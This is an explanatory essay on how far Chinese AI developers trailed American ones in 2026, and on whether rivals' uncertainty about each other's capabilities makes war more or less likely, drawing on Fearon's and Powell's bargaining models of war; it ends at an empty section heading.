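# Lags between competing AI developers, and whether knowing less about rivals can prevent conflict

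## What a lag between AI developers is, and how long the lags are now

A lag between AI developers is the time a trailing developer needs to reach the leading developer's current capability. It is also called the leader's lead. The developers can be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States or DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, or the states that host and back them. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones.

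The lag matters for war and peace because a capable enough AI system could give its owner military and economic power, and a rival who foresees this may want to act first. A standard result in political science is that rivals who know each other's strength can reach a bargain that both prefer to fighting. The opposing view is that such a bargain will not hold if the stronger side can break it later, and that a rival who does not know how far behind it is may have less reason to attack. Both views depend on how long lags are and how well anyone can know their length.

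### Terms

A lead is the amount of time by which one developer is ahead of another. A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority so great that nobody can resist its holder or force it to keep its promises. A six-month lead might or might not be enough to produce such an advantage.

An attack is preventive if a side strikes because it expects its rival to be stronger later, and preemptive if it strikes because it believes its rival is about to attack. Suppose a government calculates that a foreign laboratory will be beyond its reach in two years, and sabotages the laboratory's data centres now. That attack is preventive, even if the foreign government had no plans against anyone. If the first government had instead seen preparations for a cyberattack on its power grid and hit the attackers' servers the night before, its attack would have been preemptive. If a lead is worth fighting over,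 worry that it will grow is mainly a reason for preventive attack.

"Conflict" between AI developers covers two harms. Rivals may attack or sabotage each other, by means ranging from corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. Or a developer rushing to win may skip safety work and cause an accident. News about a rival's progress could make one harm more likely and the other less likely, so an argument about one does not carry over to the other.

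### How to measure a lag

Evaluators can't measure capability directly, so they use a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with answers they can score, as a stand-in. If the leader first reached a given score on date T and the follower first reached it on date D, the lag at that score is D − T. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) sets out this formula and applies it to every model on a public index.

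Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google therefore had a model at least as capable as Kimi K2.6 153 days earlier, so Moonshot AI's lag was about five months.

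The gap in points can change while the lag in months stays the same. When Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7, about 6 points higher. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap widened to nearly 8 points. The lag was still five months, the time between the release of Gemini 3 Pro and that of Kimi K2.6, the model matched with it.

Sometimes the lag in months and the gap in points give different impressions. According to yaroslavvb, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on the index run by the company Artificial Analysis. That matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60. A lag of 3.4 months suggests a close race, but whether a nine-point gap does depends on how hard those points are to gain. If the leader's latest jump is unusually hard to copy, the lag will lengthen well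 before any matched pair of models can show it.

D − T also looks backwards, since it measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A worried government wants to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position. The two intervals are equal only while both sides improve at the same rate. Suppose the leader gains 16 points a year and is 8 points ahead, so the follower is where the leader was six months ago. A follower that gains only 12 points a year will need eight months to reach the leader's present score. Nobody can measure this catch-up time in advance, so evaluators publish D − T and readers treat it as a forecast.

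### The estimates from 2026

Most published lags compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through a service the developer controls. This is a comparison of release policies rather than countries, but in 2026 the two comparisons are nearly the same, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models and American companies make the strongest closed ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, for instance, scored slightly below the open Kimi K2.6, also a Chinese model, on Epoch's index.

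Three organizations publish estimates of lags along with their methods. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026), and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skills. Epoch AI compares open and closed models in general and lists its newer results in *Open-weight models*.

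| Evaluator and date | Trailing model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five domains | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model on each day | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
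| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI took its method from the scoring of school exams. Item response theory treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It assigns every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance that model i solves task j at

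p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − δj)).

CAISI fitted this equation to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, gave each of the five domains equal weight, and drew trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models by release date. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The fit also measures the gap in points, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has about fourteen times the odds of solving a given task. It would solve roughly 93 percent of tasks at the difficulty where DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half.

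Epoch AI's estimate of four months for the same spring uses a more lenient rule. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled its benchmark data many times and refitted the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in as few as 5 percent of those resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The gap over the period averaged 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch likens that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so the same data can also support a lag of more than eight months.

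UK AISI measured the lag in cyber skills by matching models with similar performance. It gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and also tested them in simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In the simulated networks, which require a model to chain dozens of steps, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also warns that the four-to-seven-month figure can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch's longer cyber lag in October is consistent with those jumps being slow to copy, but Epoch used different tests, which may explain the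 difference.

Whether the lag is growing or shrinking depends on the measure. Epoch AI's earlier study, which ran from January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months, so by its measure the lag has since lengthened slightly. In cyber, UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so that lag has since shortened. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited outside data showing a general gap of four to eight months, which had narrowed over two years.

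### Claims of a narrowing and a widening gap

Most of these press reports from the second half of 2026 described China catching up with the US in AI, but one warned that it could fall behind. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model's high rankings with earlier estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. A week later, ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, showing Chinese models trailing by 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are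 under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months, under pressure from export controls on chips and from American efforts to stop distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

A percentage gap and a lag in months can move in opposite directions, so these reports may all be accurate. The percentage is the worse guide, partly because many scores have no natural zero. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, attributes to Stanford's AI Index a gap of 2.7 percent in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The underlying ratings were 1,503 and 1,464. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage by two fifths without any change in voters' preferences. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point gap means that voters prefer the higher-rated model in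 about 56 of 100 contests.

Easy tests also shrink the percentage, because no model can score above 100. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 percent on one mathematics benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 99. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 respectively.

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the test used, as Kimi K3 shows. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world in July. In the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well short of the best American models. One test asked models to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome,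 control over what the target executes, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, against 28.5 for the leaders, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. These results are preliminary and cover only cyber capabilities, but they are enough to reject the claim that the American lead had vanished.

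Together, the evaluations with published methods support a lag of roughly six months through 2026, give or take about two months. No trend appears on every measure. Ahmed's figure of nine months would be a real increase if other evaluators confirm it.

### How long one company stays in front

Leads between American companies are much shorter, and first place changes often. In Epoch AI's table, Google took first place with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI passed it 23 days later with GPT-5.2. Google regained first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 and held it for 14 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. The data don't support dates this precise, because Epoch's uncertainty ranges for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 almost coincide and either could have been the better model. The Korea Times reported that Kimi K3 had also lost ground, dropping from third to ninth by mid-September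 as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models.

The meaning of "the leader" therefore depends on whether we are comparing countries or companies. A country can be ahead for years even if no company in it is ahead for more than a few weeks at a time.

### What outsiders cannot see

Every figure so far is based on models that developers let others test. Epoch AI cautions that its estimate may understate the true gap because closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its table lists one such system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and gives it no score.

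The effect on a measured lag is simple to work out. If the leader holds each model for some months before release, and the follower also holds its models for a time, then

true lag = measured lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

If the measured lag is six months, and the leader waits four months to release a model while the follower waits one, the true lag is nine months. Outsiders know the measured lag fairly well but usually have to guess how long each developer waits. A leader that starts holding its models for longer will appear to be losing ground even if its internal position stays the same.

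Developers can also tune their models to the tests. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the leaders, while CAISI found a lag of eight months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks beforehand and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI measured it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Other errors can overstate the gap. UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underrated open models because it did not try to get the best performance out of them, and the LessWrong analysis says that some outside companies that host open models may run degraded versions.

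Distillation makes a follower's score harder to interpret, because a company that trains on a rival's outputs may match last winter's leading model without being able to build the next one unaided. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of deliberately extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on such extraction. Both accusations come from the American side of the rivalry. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible reason why that model does so much worse on cyber attacks than its general ranking would suggest.

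ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow America closely. Besides distilling American models, it says, Chinese laboratories adopt methods that American ones have already shown to work, buy the same training materials for less, read the same blog posts and, in some cases, benefit from spying. If the estimate is right, the time China needs to reach a given capability depends on whether American companies have already released a model that has it. The backward-looking lag would then be a poor forecast of what happens after the leader stops releasing models.

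A developer may conceal a training run altogether. Training gives off no signal the public can detect, unlike a missile test, and a run can take place on hardware in another country. Heffernan reports accusations that Moonshot AI trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded, and no public evidence settles the matter.

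Such doubts influence policy whether or not anything is hidden. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, but people in Washington still worry that benchmarks miss something or that China has a secret advantage. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that the United States can slow its AI development by no more than the length of its lead. When Qian asked people in Washington how long a lead would be long enough, nobody had a clear answer.

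### What outsiders can see

The physical side of AI is much easier to observe. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, including its cooling equipment and electrical substations. The data centre also needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and either one usually leaves a record of permits and contracts. Chip makers publish their sales, and large technology companies publish their spending. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, against about $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in AI computing power at roughly sixteen to one.

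Counts of buildings and chips put an upper limit on what a developer could be training, but they are a weak guide to what it has achieved. Heffernan summarises an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, according to which a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead over China of about thirteen months. The measured lead is about six and a half months. Someone relying only on these counts would have overestimated the lead by a factor of two, because satellite images don't show what China learned from American models.

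The same chips can also be used to train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the two uses are hard to tell apart from outside. Epoch AI's table shows how much less outsiders know about some models than others. For many open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025, Epoch estimates the computing power used in training and labels the estimate "confident". It labels its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative" and gives none for Gemini 3 Pro.

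Outsiders can see almost nothing of a developer's algorithms and internal test results. A new method that halves the computing power needed for a given capability doesn't change the developer's buildings or increase its electricity use, and the developer can keep the method secret until it has a product to sell. Information does leak through departing staff, conversation and espionage, but it reaches only some rivals. Governments probably know more than the public does, and the House Homeland Security Committee attached a classified annex to its report. Rivals' intelligence services also keep secret how much they have learned, so a developer that is ahead cannot be certain whether its competitors know the size of its lead.

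## The view that full information prevents war

According to one standard theory of war, not knowing how strong a rival is can lead to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war harms both sides, two governments that fight could both have done better by agreeing on the outcome beforehand. An explanation of a war between rational governments must therefore show what kept them from a settlement they both preferred, as well as what one of them stood to gain from fighting.

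### The bargaining model of war

Fearon treats war as a lottery with an entry fee. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Each also pays a cost, cA or cB, measured as a share of the prize. War is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. If x is the share A gets in a peaceful division, both sides prefer peace whenever

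p − cA < x < p + cB.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so a division acceptable to both sides exists whenever that cost is positive.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, A would win with probability 0.6, and war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Those values add up to 80 rather than 100 because the war would destroy 20. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both sides better off than war.

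If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would shift to between 70 and 90. B would get less, but it would still do better by settling than by fighting. On this reasoning, a lead in AI changes the terms the trailing side has to accept but does not by itself give it a reason to attack.

The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it, and that leaders do not prefer a gamble to a sure share of the same average value. The prize must also be divisible. Fearon thinks most prizes are, because states can add side payments or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

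The costs in the formula are relative to what is at stake. If the war did the same damage but the prize was worth 1,000, each side's cost would be 1 percent of the prize, and the bargaining range would run only from 59 to 61 percent. A deal would still be possible, but a much smaller mistake would be enough to miss it. Advanced AI would be a prize of this kind if it decided which country dominates the world.

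Several familiar explanations of war fail Fearon's test. No world government stops states from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they would choose an option that costs them both. Nor is it enough that the expected benefits of war exceed its costs. War is worth 50 to A in the example, and a peaceful share of 60 is still better. Three explanations survive:

- Private information: one side knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to misrepresent it.
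- A commitment problem: one side would have a reason to break the bargain later.
- An indivisible prize: no compromise is possible.

Fearon found the last of these the least convincing, and Powell (2006) argued that it is really a commitment problem.

### How a mistaken estimate removes the deal

Suppose A's chance of winning is still 0.6, but B wrongly believes it is 0.3. B then expects to win with probability 0.7, so it demands at least its expected value from war, 70 − 10 = 60. A demands at least 50. These demands total 110, but the prize is worth only 100, so no deal is possible. If B learned the truth, its minimum demand would fall to 30, and deals giving A between 50 and 70 would be possible again.

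The table shows how the range changes with B's belief. A's true chance is 0.6 throughout, and A knows it.

| B's estimate of A's chance | What B thinks war is worth to it | Shares for A that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 50 to 90 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| 0.45 | 45 | 50 to 55 |
| 0.3 | 60 | None |

Most mistakes in this example don't cause a war. A deal becomes impossible only when B's estimate falls below 0.4, which means B underrates A by more than the two sides' combined losses from a war. If B overrates A, the range of possible deals widens, because B will settle for less than it could have held out for. Ignorance prevents a deal only if it makes the two sides, taken together, too confident of winning.

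*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI could produce this kind of overconfidence. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count aircraft or missiles, and the available tests are imprecise, so the two sides may judge the balance of power differently. One side could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Both might then go to war expecting to win.

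For spring 2026, Epoch AI's main method put the lag at four months, and CAISI put it at eight. But a disagreement about the lag rules out a peaceful deal only if it makes rivals disagree enough about who would win a war. Nobody has a reliable way to convert months of lag into a probability of victory, so it is hard to say how dangerous a four-month error would be.

Sharing data also might not end such disagreements. In Fearon's model, rational governments with the same information reach the same estimate, so a disagreement must come from something that only one side knows. He accepted that real analysts may also disagree simply because war is complicated. Epoch AI and CAISI both studied models that outsiders could use, and they still got different answers. Fearon also said that a rational government should raise its estimate of a rival's strength when the rival refuses to back down, but he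 knew of no clear case of leaders doing so.

War can break out even when both sides agree about relative strength, if one is unsure how much the other is willing to suffer. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6, but A doesn't know what a war would cost B. A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the cost would be 30 and a 40 percent chance that it would be 10. If A demands 70 of the 100 at stake, B will give in either way, since the 30 it keeps is at least as much as it would expect from fighting. If A demands 90, B will give in if its cost is 30 but fight if its cost is 10.

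The larger demand gives A a 60 percent chance of getting 90 and a 40 percent chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 74. That is more than the 70 it could get for certain, so A demands 90 and risks war. If A knew B's cost, it would demand whichever amount B would accept, and there would be no war.

### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

In the last example, if a war would cost B only 10, B could tell A so. If A believed this, it would demand 70 instead of 90, and there would be no war. But B would also want to make this claim if its true cost were 30, because A's lower demand would leave it with 30 instead of 10. A therefore has no reason to believe the claim. Fearon proved more generally that if B loses nothing by making a statement, and A doesn't choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war stays the same.

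He found the problem in the July crisis of 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg three days earlier, and the warning had little effect. Germany's chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly he supported Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Partly as a result, Britain may not have seen the need for a stronger warning to Germany until 29 July, when backing down had become harder.

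Sometimes a side gains more by hiding its strength than by exaggerating it. Suppose A's 0.6 chance of winning depends on a secret way into B's military networks. If A proves it has this access, B will block it, and A's chance will drop to 0.4. War would then be worth only 30 to A, and the bargaining range would run from 30 to 50. Even the best deal in that range is worth no more to A than going to war with its secret intact, which is also worth 50. A therefore has no reason to tell B, even though B's ignorance may lead to war.

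Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Those estimates add up to nearly 150%, so a deal would have been possible only if the two sides stood to lose at least about half the value of the prize by fighting. Japan had better intelligence than Russia and knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, Japan could not just announce this, because the Russians would not have believed it. Explaining how it planned to win would have given away the plan.

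A strong side also risks little by hiding its strength. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) points out that a strong leader can always negotiate as a weaker one would, and will still fight better if negotiations fail.

Fearon lists several ways for a state to show that it is serious, including building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public threats that would embarrass its leaders if they backed down. These make the state's statements more believable because they involve burdens or risks that a bluffing state might not accept. They can also make war more likely. For example, a government that has mobilised its army will find it harder to back down.

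An AI developer can show how capable its model is by letting others test it. A high score on a private test is hard to fake with a weak model, so it is better evidence than an announcement. But releasing the model also lets rivals train on its outputs, and a more thorough inspection could expose the developer's methods. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that a state may prefer an arms race to an agreement if verifying the agreement would reveal security secrets.

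States are probably least likely to be open about military and intelligence uses of AI. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that they have strategic reasons to conceal the models, data and even evaluation standards they use for such work. Yet this is the information a rival would most need to judge its chances in a war.

Intentions are even harder to prove. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's later work on signalling to a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its rival doesn't know whether the state would use that advantage to override the rival's sovereignty. A state that would hold back wants to show this so that its rival doesn't attack first, but a state that planned to dominate would make the same promises.

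Private information does not always lead to war, since states always have secrets and usually stay at peace. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, more openness between AI rivals would lower the odds of war without ruling it out.

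### Kreps's case for a faster and more visible race

The strongest application of this view to AI is a paper by the political scientist Sarah Kreps. It appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The volume also includes a paper by Fearon on AI and nuclear weapons. Kreps uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields.

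Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". Governments know that something powerful is coming, but they don't know how close their rivals are or what those rivals intend. She draws on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. If a government can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive, it will assume the worst and may decide to strike before it falls further behind. Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

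In her view, faster progress would get the world through this period sooner. If governments could also watch the progress as it happened, they would form steadier expectations of one another. AGI could then forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or economic sanctions. Rivals whose systems made similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other's moves.

This last benefit is the least certain. Better forecasting would help when governments misjudge each other because war is complicated, but it would help less when they deliberately conceal information. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that bargaining failures of the kind Fearon described come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not solve them by default. A government that gains from bluffing today would still gain from it if better forecasting systems existed, and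 it could feed them false information about itself.

Kreps assumes what she calls a moderate level of transparency. Key governments and competing companies could see benchmark results, the scale of training runs or other signs of capability, but developers could keep their full designs and training data secret. She gives published evaluations and estimates of computing power as examples of this transparency.

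Outsiders already have some of this information, but little of it covers unreleased models, which a worried government would most want to know about. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, expects companies and countries to have roughly this intermediate level of knowledge by default. He adds that even an exact count of everyone's chips would leave out who controls the chips, how they use them and how good their algorithms are.

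Kreps also concedes that rivals may not stay open. She describes a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. If one state discloses its progress and another hides its own, the open state may be at a disadvantage. She suggests that China might calculate that secrecy would give it an early advantage in modelling crises or deceiving its rivals.

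She answers that openness can grow in small steps that each side can check. States could track computing power, audit hardware and monitor energy use without seeing a rival's code, and all of them want to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation. This is reasonable, but these steps reveal how much a rival is investing much better than what it has achieved, so a state could accept all of them and still hide the secret that would decide a war.

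The US–China talks of 2026 are similarly limited. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would meet by November. In November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither side would learn from it how far ahead the other was. The China analyst Paul Triolo told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the channel's survival would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

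The volume's editors contrast Kreps with Brundage, who sees the speed of the race as a danger in itself. He expects competition to push developers to cut corners on safety and security. Yet he agrees with Kreps about the danger of poor information. He writes that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. He calls this preemptive war, though an attack meant to stop a future capability is preventive. Both want rivals to be able to check on each other, but they disagree about whether moving faster would help.

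According to the editors, the answer will probably depend on whether Brundage is right about the effects of competitive pressure, and on whether that pressure also makes openness less likely. How soon AGI arrives also matters. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so faster development could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the period of uncertainty is nearly over, and faster development could not shorten it by much.

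Faster progress also makes any delay in information more serious. If the leading developer improves by 16 points a year on a capability index and keeps each model secret for four months, its rivals are unaware of about 5 points of progress. If it improves twice as fast with the same delay, they are unaware of about 11. The uncertain period would end sooner, but rivals would know less about each other while it lasted. Kreps's argument therefore supports openness much more strongly than it supports speed.

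### The assumption that both sides keep the bargain

Even complete openness would only show rivals which bargains they both prefer to war. To prevent a war, they must also keep the bargain they choose. In the original example, telling B the truth lets the two sides agree on a split of 60 for A and 40 for B. But if A will be much stronger next year and nothing can stop it from demanding 90 then, B may decide to fight now even if it knows exactly how strong A is.

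## The view that full information fails without binding agreements

B faces a commitment problem. Better information does not help, because B's distrust is based on a correct forecast. A could sign a treaty today promising to stop at 60, but no court or police force has the power to make A honour it.

In Fearon's account of this problem, neither side has secrets or changes its aims. The declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

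Fearon found an example in Germany's view of Russia before 1914. German leaders watched Russia's army grow and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which could break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in exchange for not being attacked. But a stronger Russia would have gained by pushing harder, and Austria would have had to put up with it, so Germany would have had little reason to trust such a promise. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but he thinks it made them much more willing to risk war.

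### When the declining side fights

A simple model shows how large a shift in power has to be before it causes a war. Each year A and B divide a prize worth 1. B is the declining side, with a chance p1 of winning a war this year and a smaller chance p2 from next year on. The winner keeps the prize for good, and war reduces each side's payoff by c, measured as a share of the prize. B gives this year a weight of 1 − d and all later years together a weight of d, where d is between 0 and 1.

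Fighting now is worth p1 − c to B. If B keeps the peace, the most A can give it this year is the whole prize. From next year A will be stronger and will leave B only what B could get by fighting, which is p2 − c. Peace is therefore worth at most

(1 − d) + d(p2 − c),

and B fights if

p1 − c > (1 − d) + d(p2 − c).

Suppose p1 = 0.5, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, and both sides know these numbers and how far B's chance of winning will fall. If it is about to fall to 0.1, war now is worth 0.4 to B and peace is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so B attacks even if A offers it everything for a year. If it will fall only to 0.45, peace is worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415, and B accepts it.

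This version assumes that A drives the hardest possible bargain once it is stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) allows for a more generous A. A would never settle for less than it could win by fighting, but it could credibly leave B the rest. A's war value next year is 1 − p2 − c, so B could receive up to p2 + c. In the first case, peace is then worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 to B, which is less than the 0.4 it expects from attacking, so B still attacks.

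The two versions differ for smaller shifts. With these numbers, B fights in Fearon's version if its future chance of winning is below about 0.43, but in Powell's only if it is below about 0.23. Between those values, peace depends on how much the stronger side will later choose to take.

The versions also differ on whether making war more destructive makes it less likely. Suppose c doubles to 0.2 and B's chance will still drop to 0.1, so that war now is worth 0.3 to B. On Powell's terms, peace is worth up to 0.37, so B no longer attacks. On Fearon's terms, A can also demand more later, because B will give up more to avoid a more destructive war. Peace is therefore still worth only 0.1 to B, and B attacks. Anyone who expects the destructiveness of a great-power war to prevent one is assuming that the stronger side will not use the threat of it to demand more.

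Powell found that in many such cases, bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In his version of the preventive war model, when both sides are patient and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, bargaining breaks down if the declining side's chance of winning drops by more than 25 percentage points.

### Sudden and gradual shifts

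The speed of a shift matters as much as its size. The table uses the first version of the model, with c = 0.1 and d = 0.9.

| B's chance this year and next | War now is worth | Peace is worth at most | B attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, then 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 0.50, then 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.415 | No |
| 0.45, then 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.37 | No |
| 0.30, then 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.235 | No |
| 0.15, then 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |

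If B's chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1 all at once, B attacks, because one year's prize isn't enough for A to compensate it for a loss of 40 percentage points. If the chance instead falls by five points a year for eight years, B never attacks. Each year A can use that year's prize to compensate B for the next five-point loss, though in the first year this takes 85 percent of the prize.

In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell describes a rising side that will have more to offer later but cannot hand over enough now, and whose promises about the future nobody believes. He also questions his own theory, because it seems to require a very large shift in power, and governments can often soften a shift by spending more on arms. He adds that the models are too general for anyone to fill in realistic values.

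That doubt is reasonable for ordinary economic growth, which rarely changes the balance of power much in a year. It is weaker for AI if, as some people expect, a breakthrough could change the balance within months.

A concession can itself cause a jump in the recipient's power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns thought Stalin would use the islands to press them for more. The leading state in AI might object for the same reason to a deal that gave a trailing state a large stock of advanced AI chips.

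### Wars between sides that know each other

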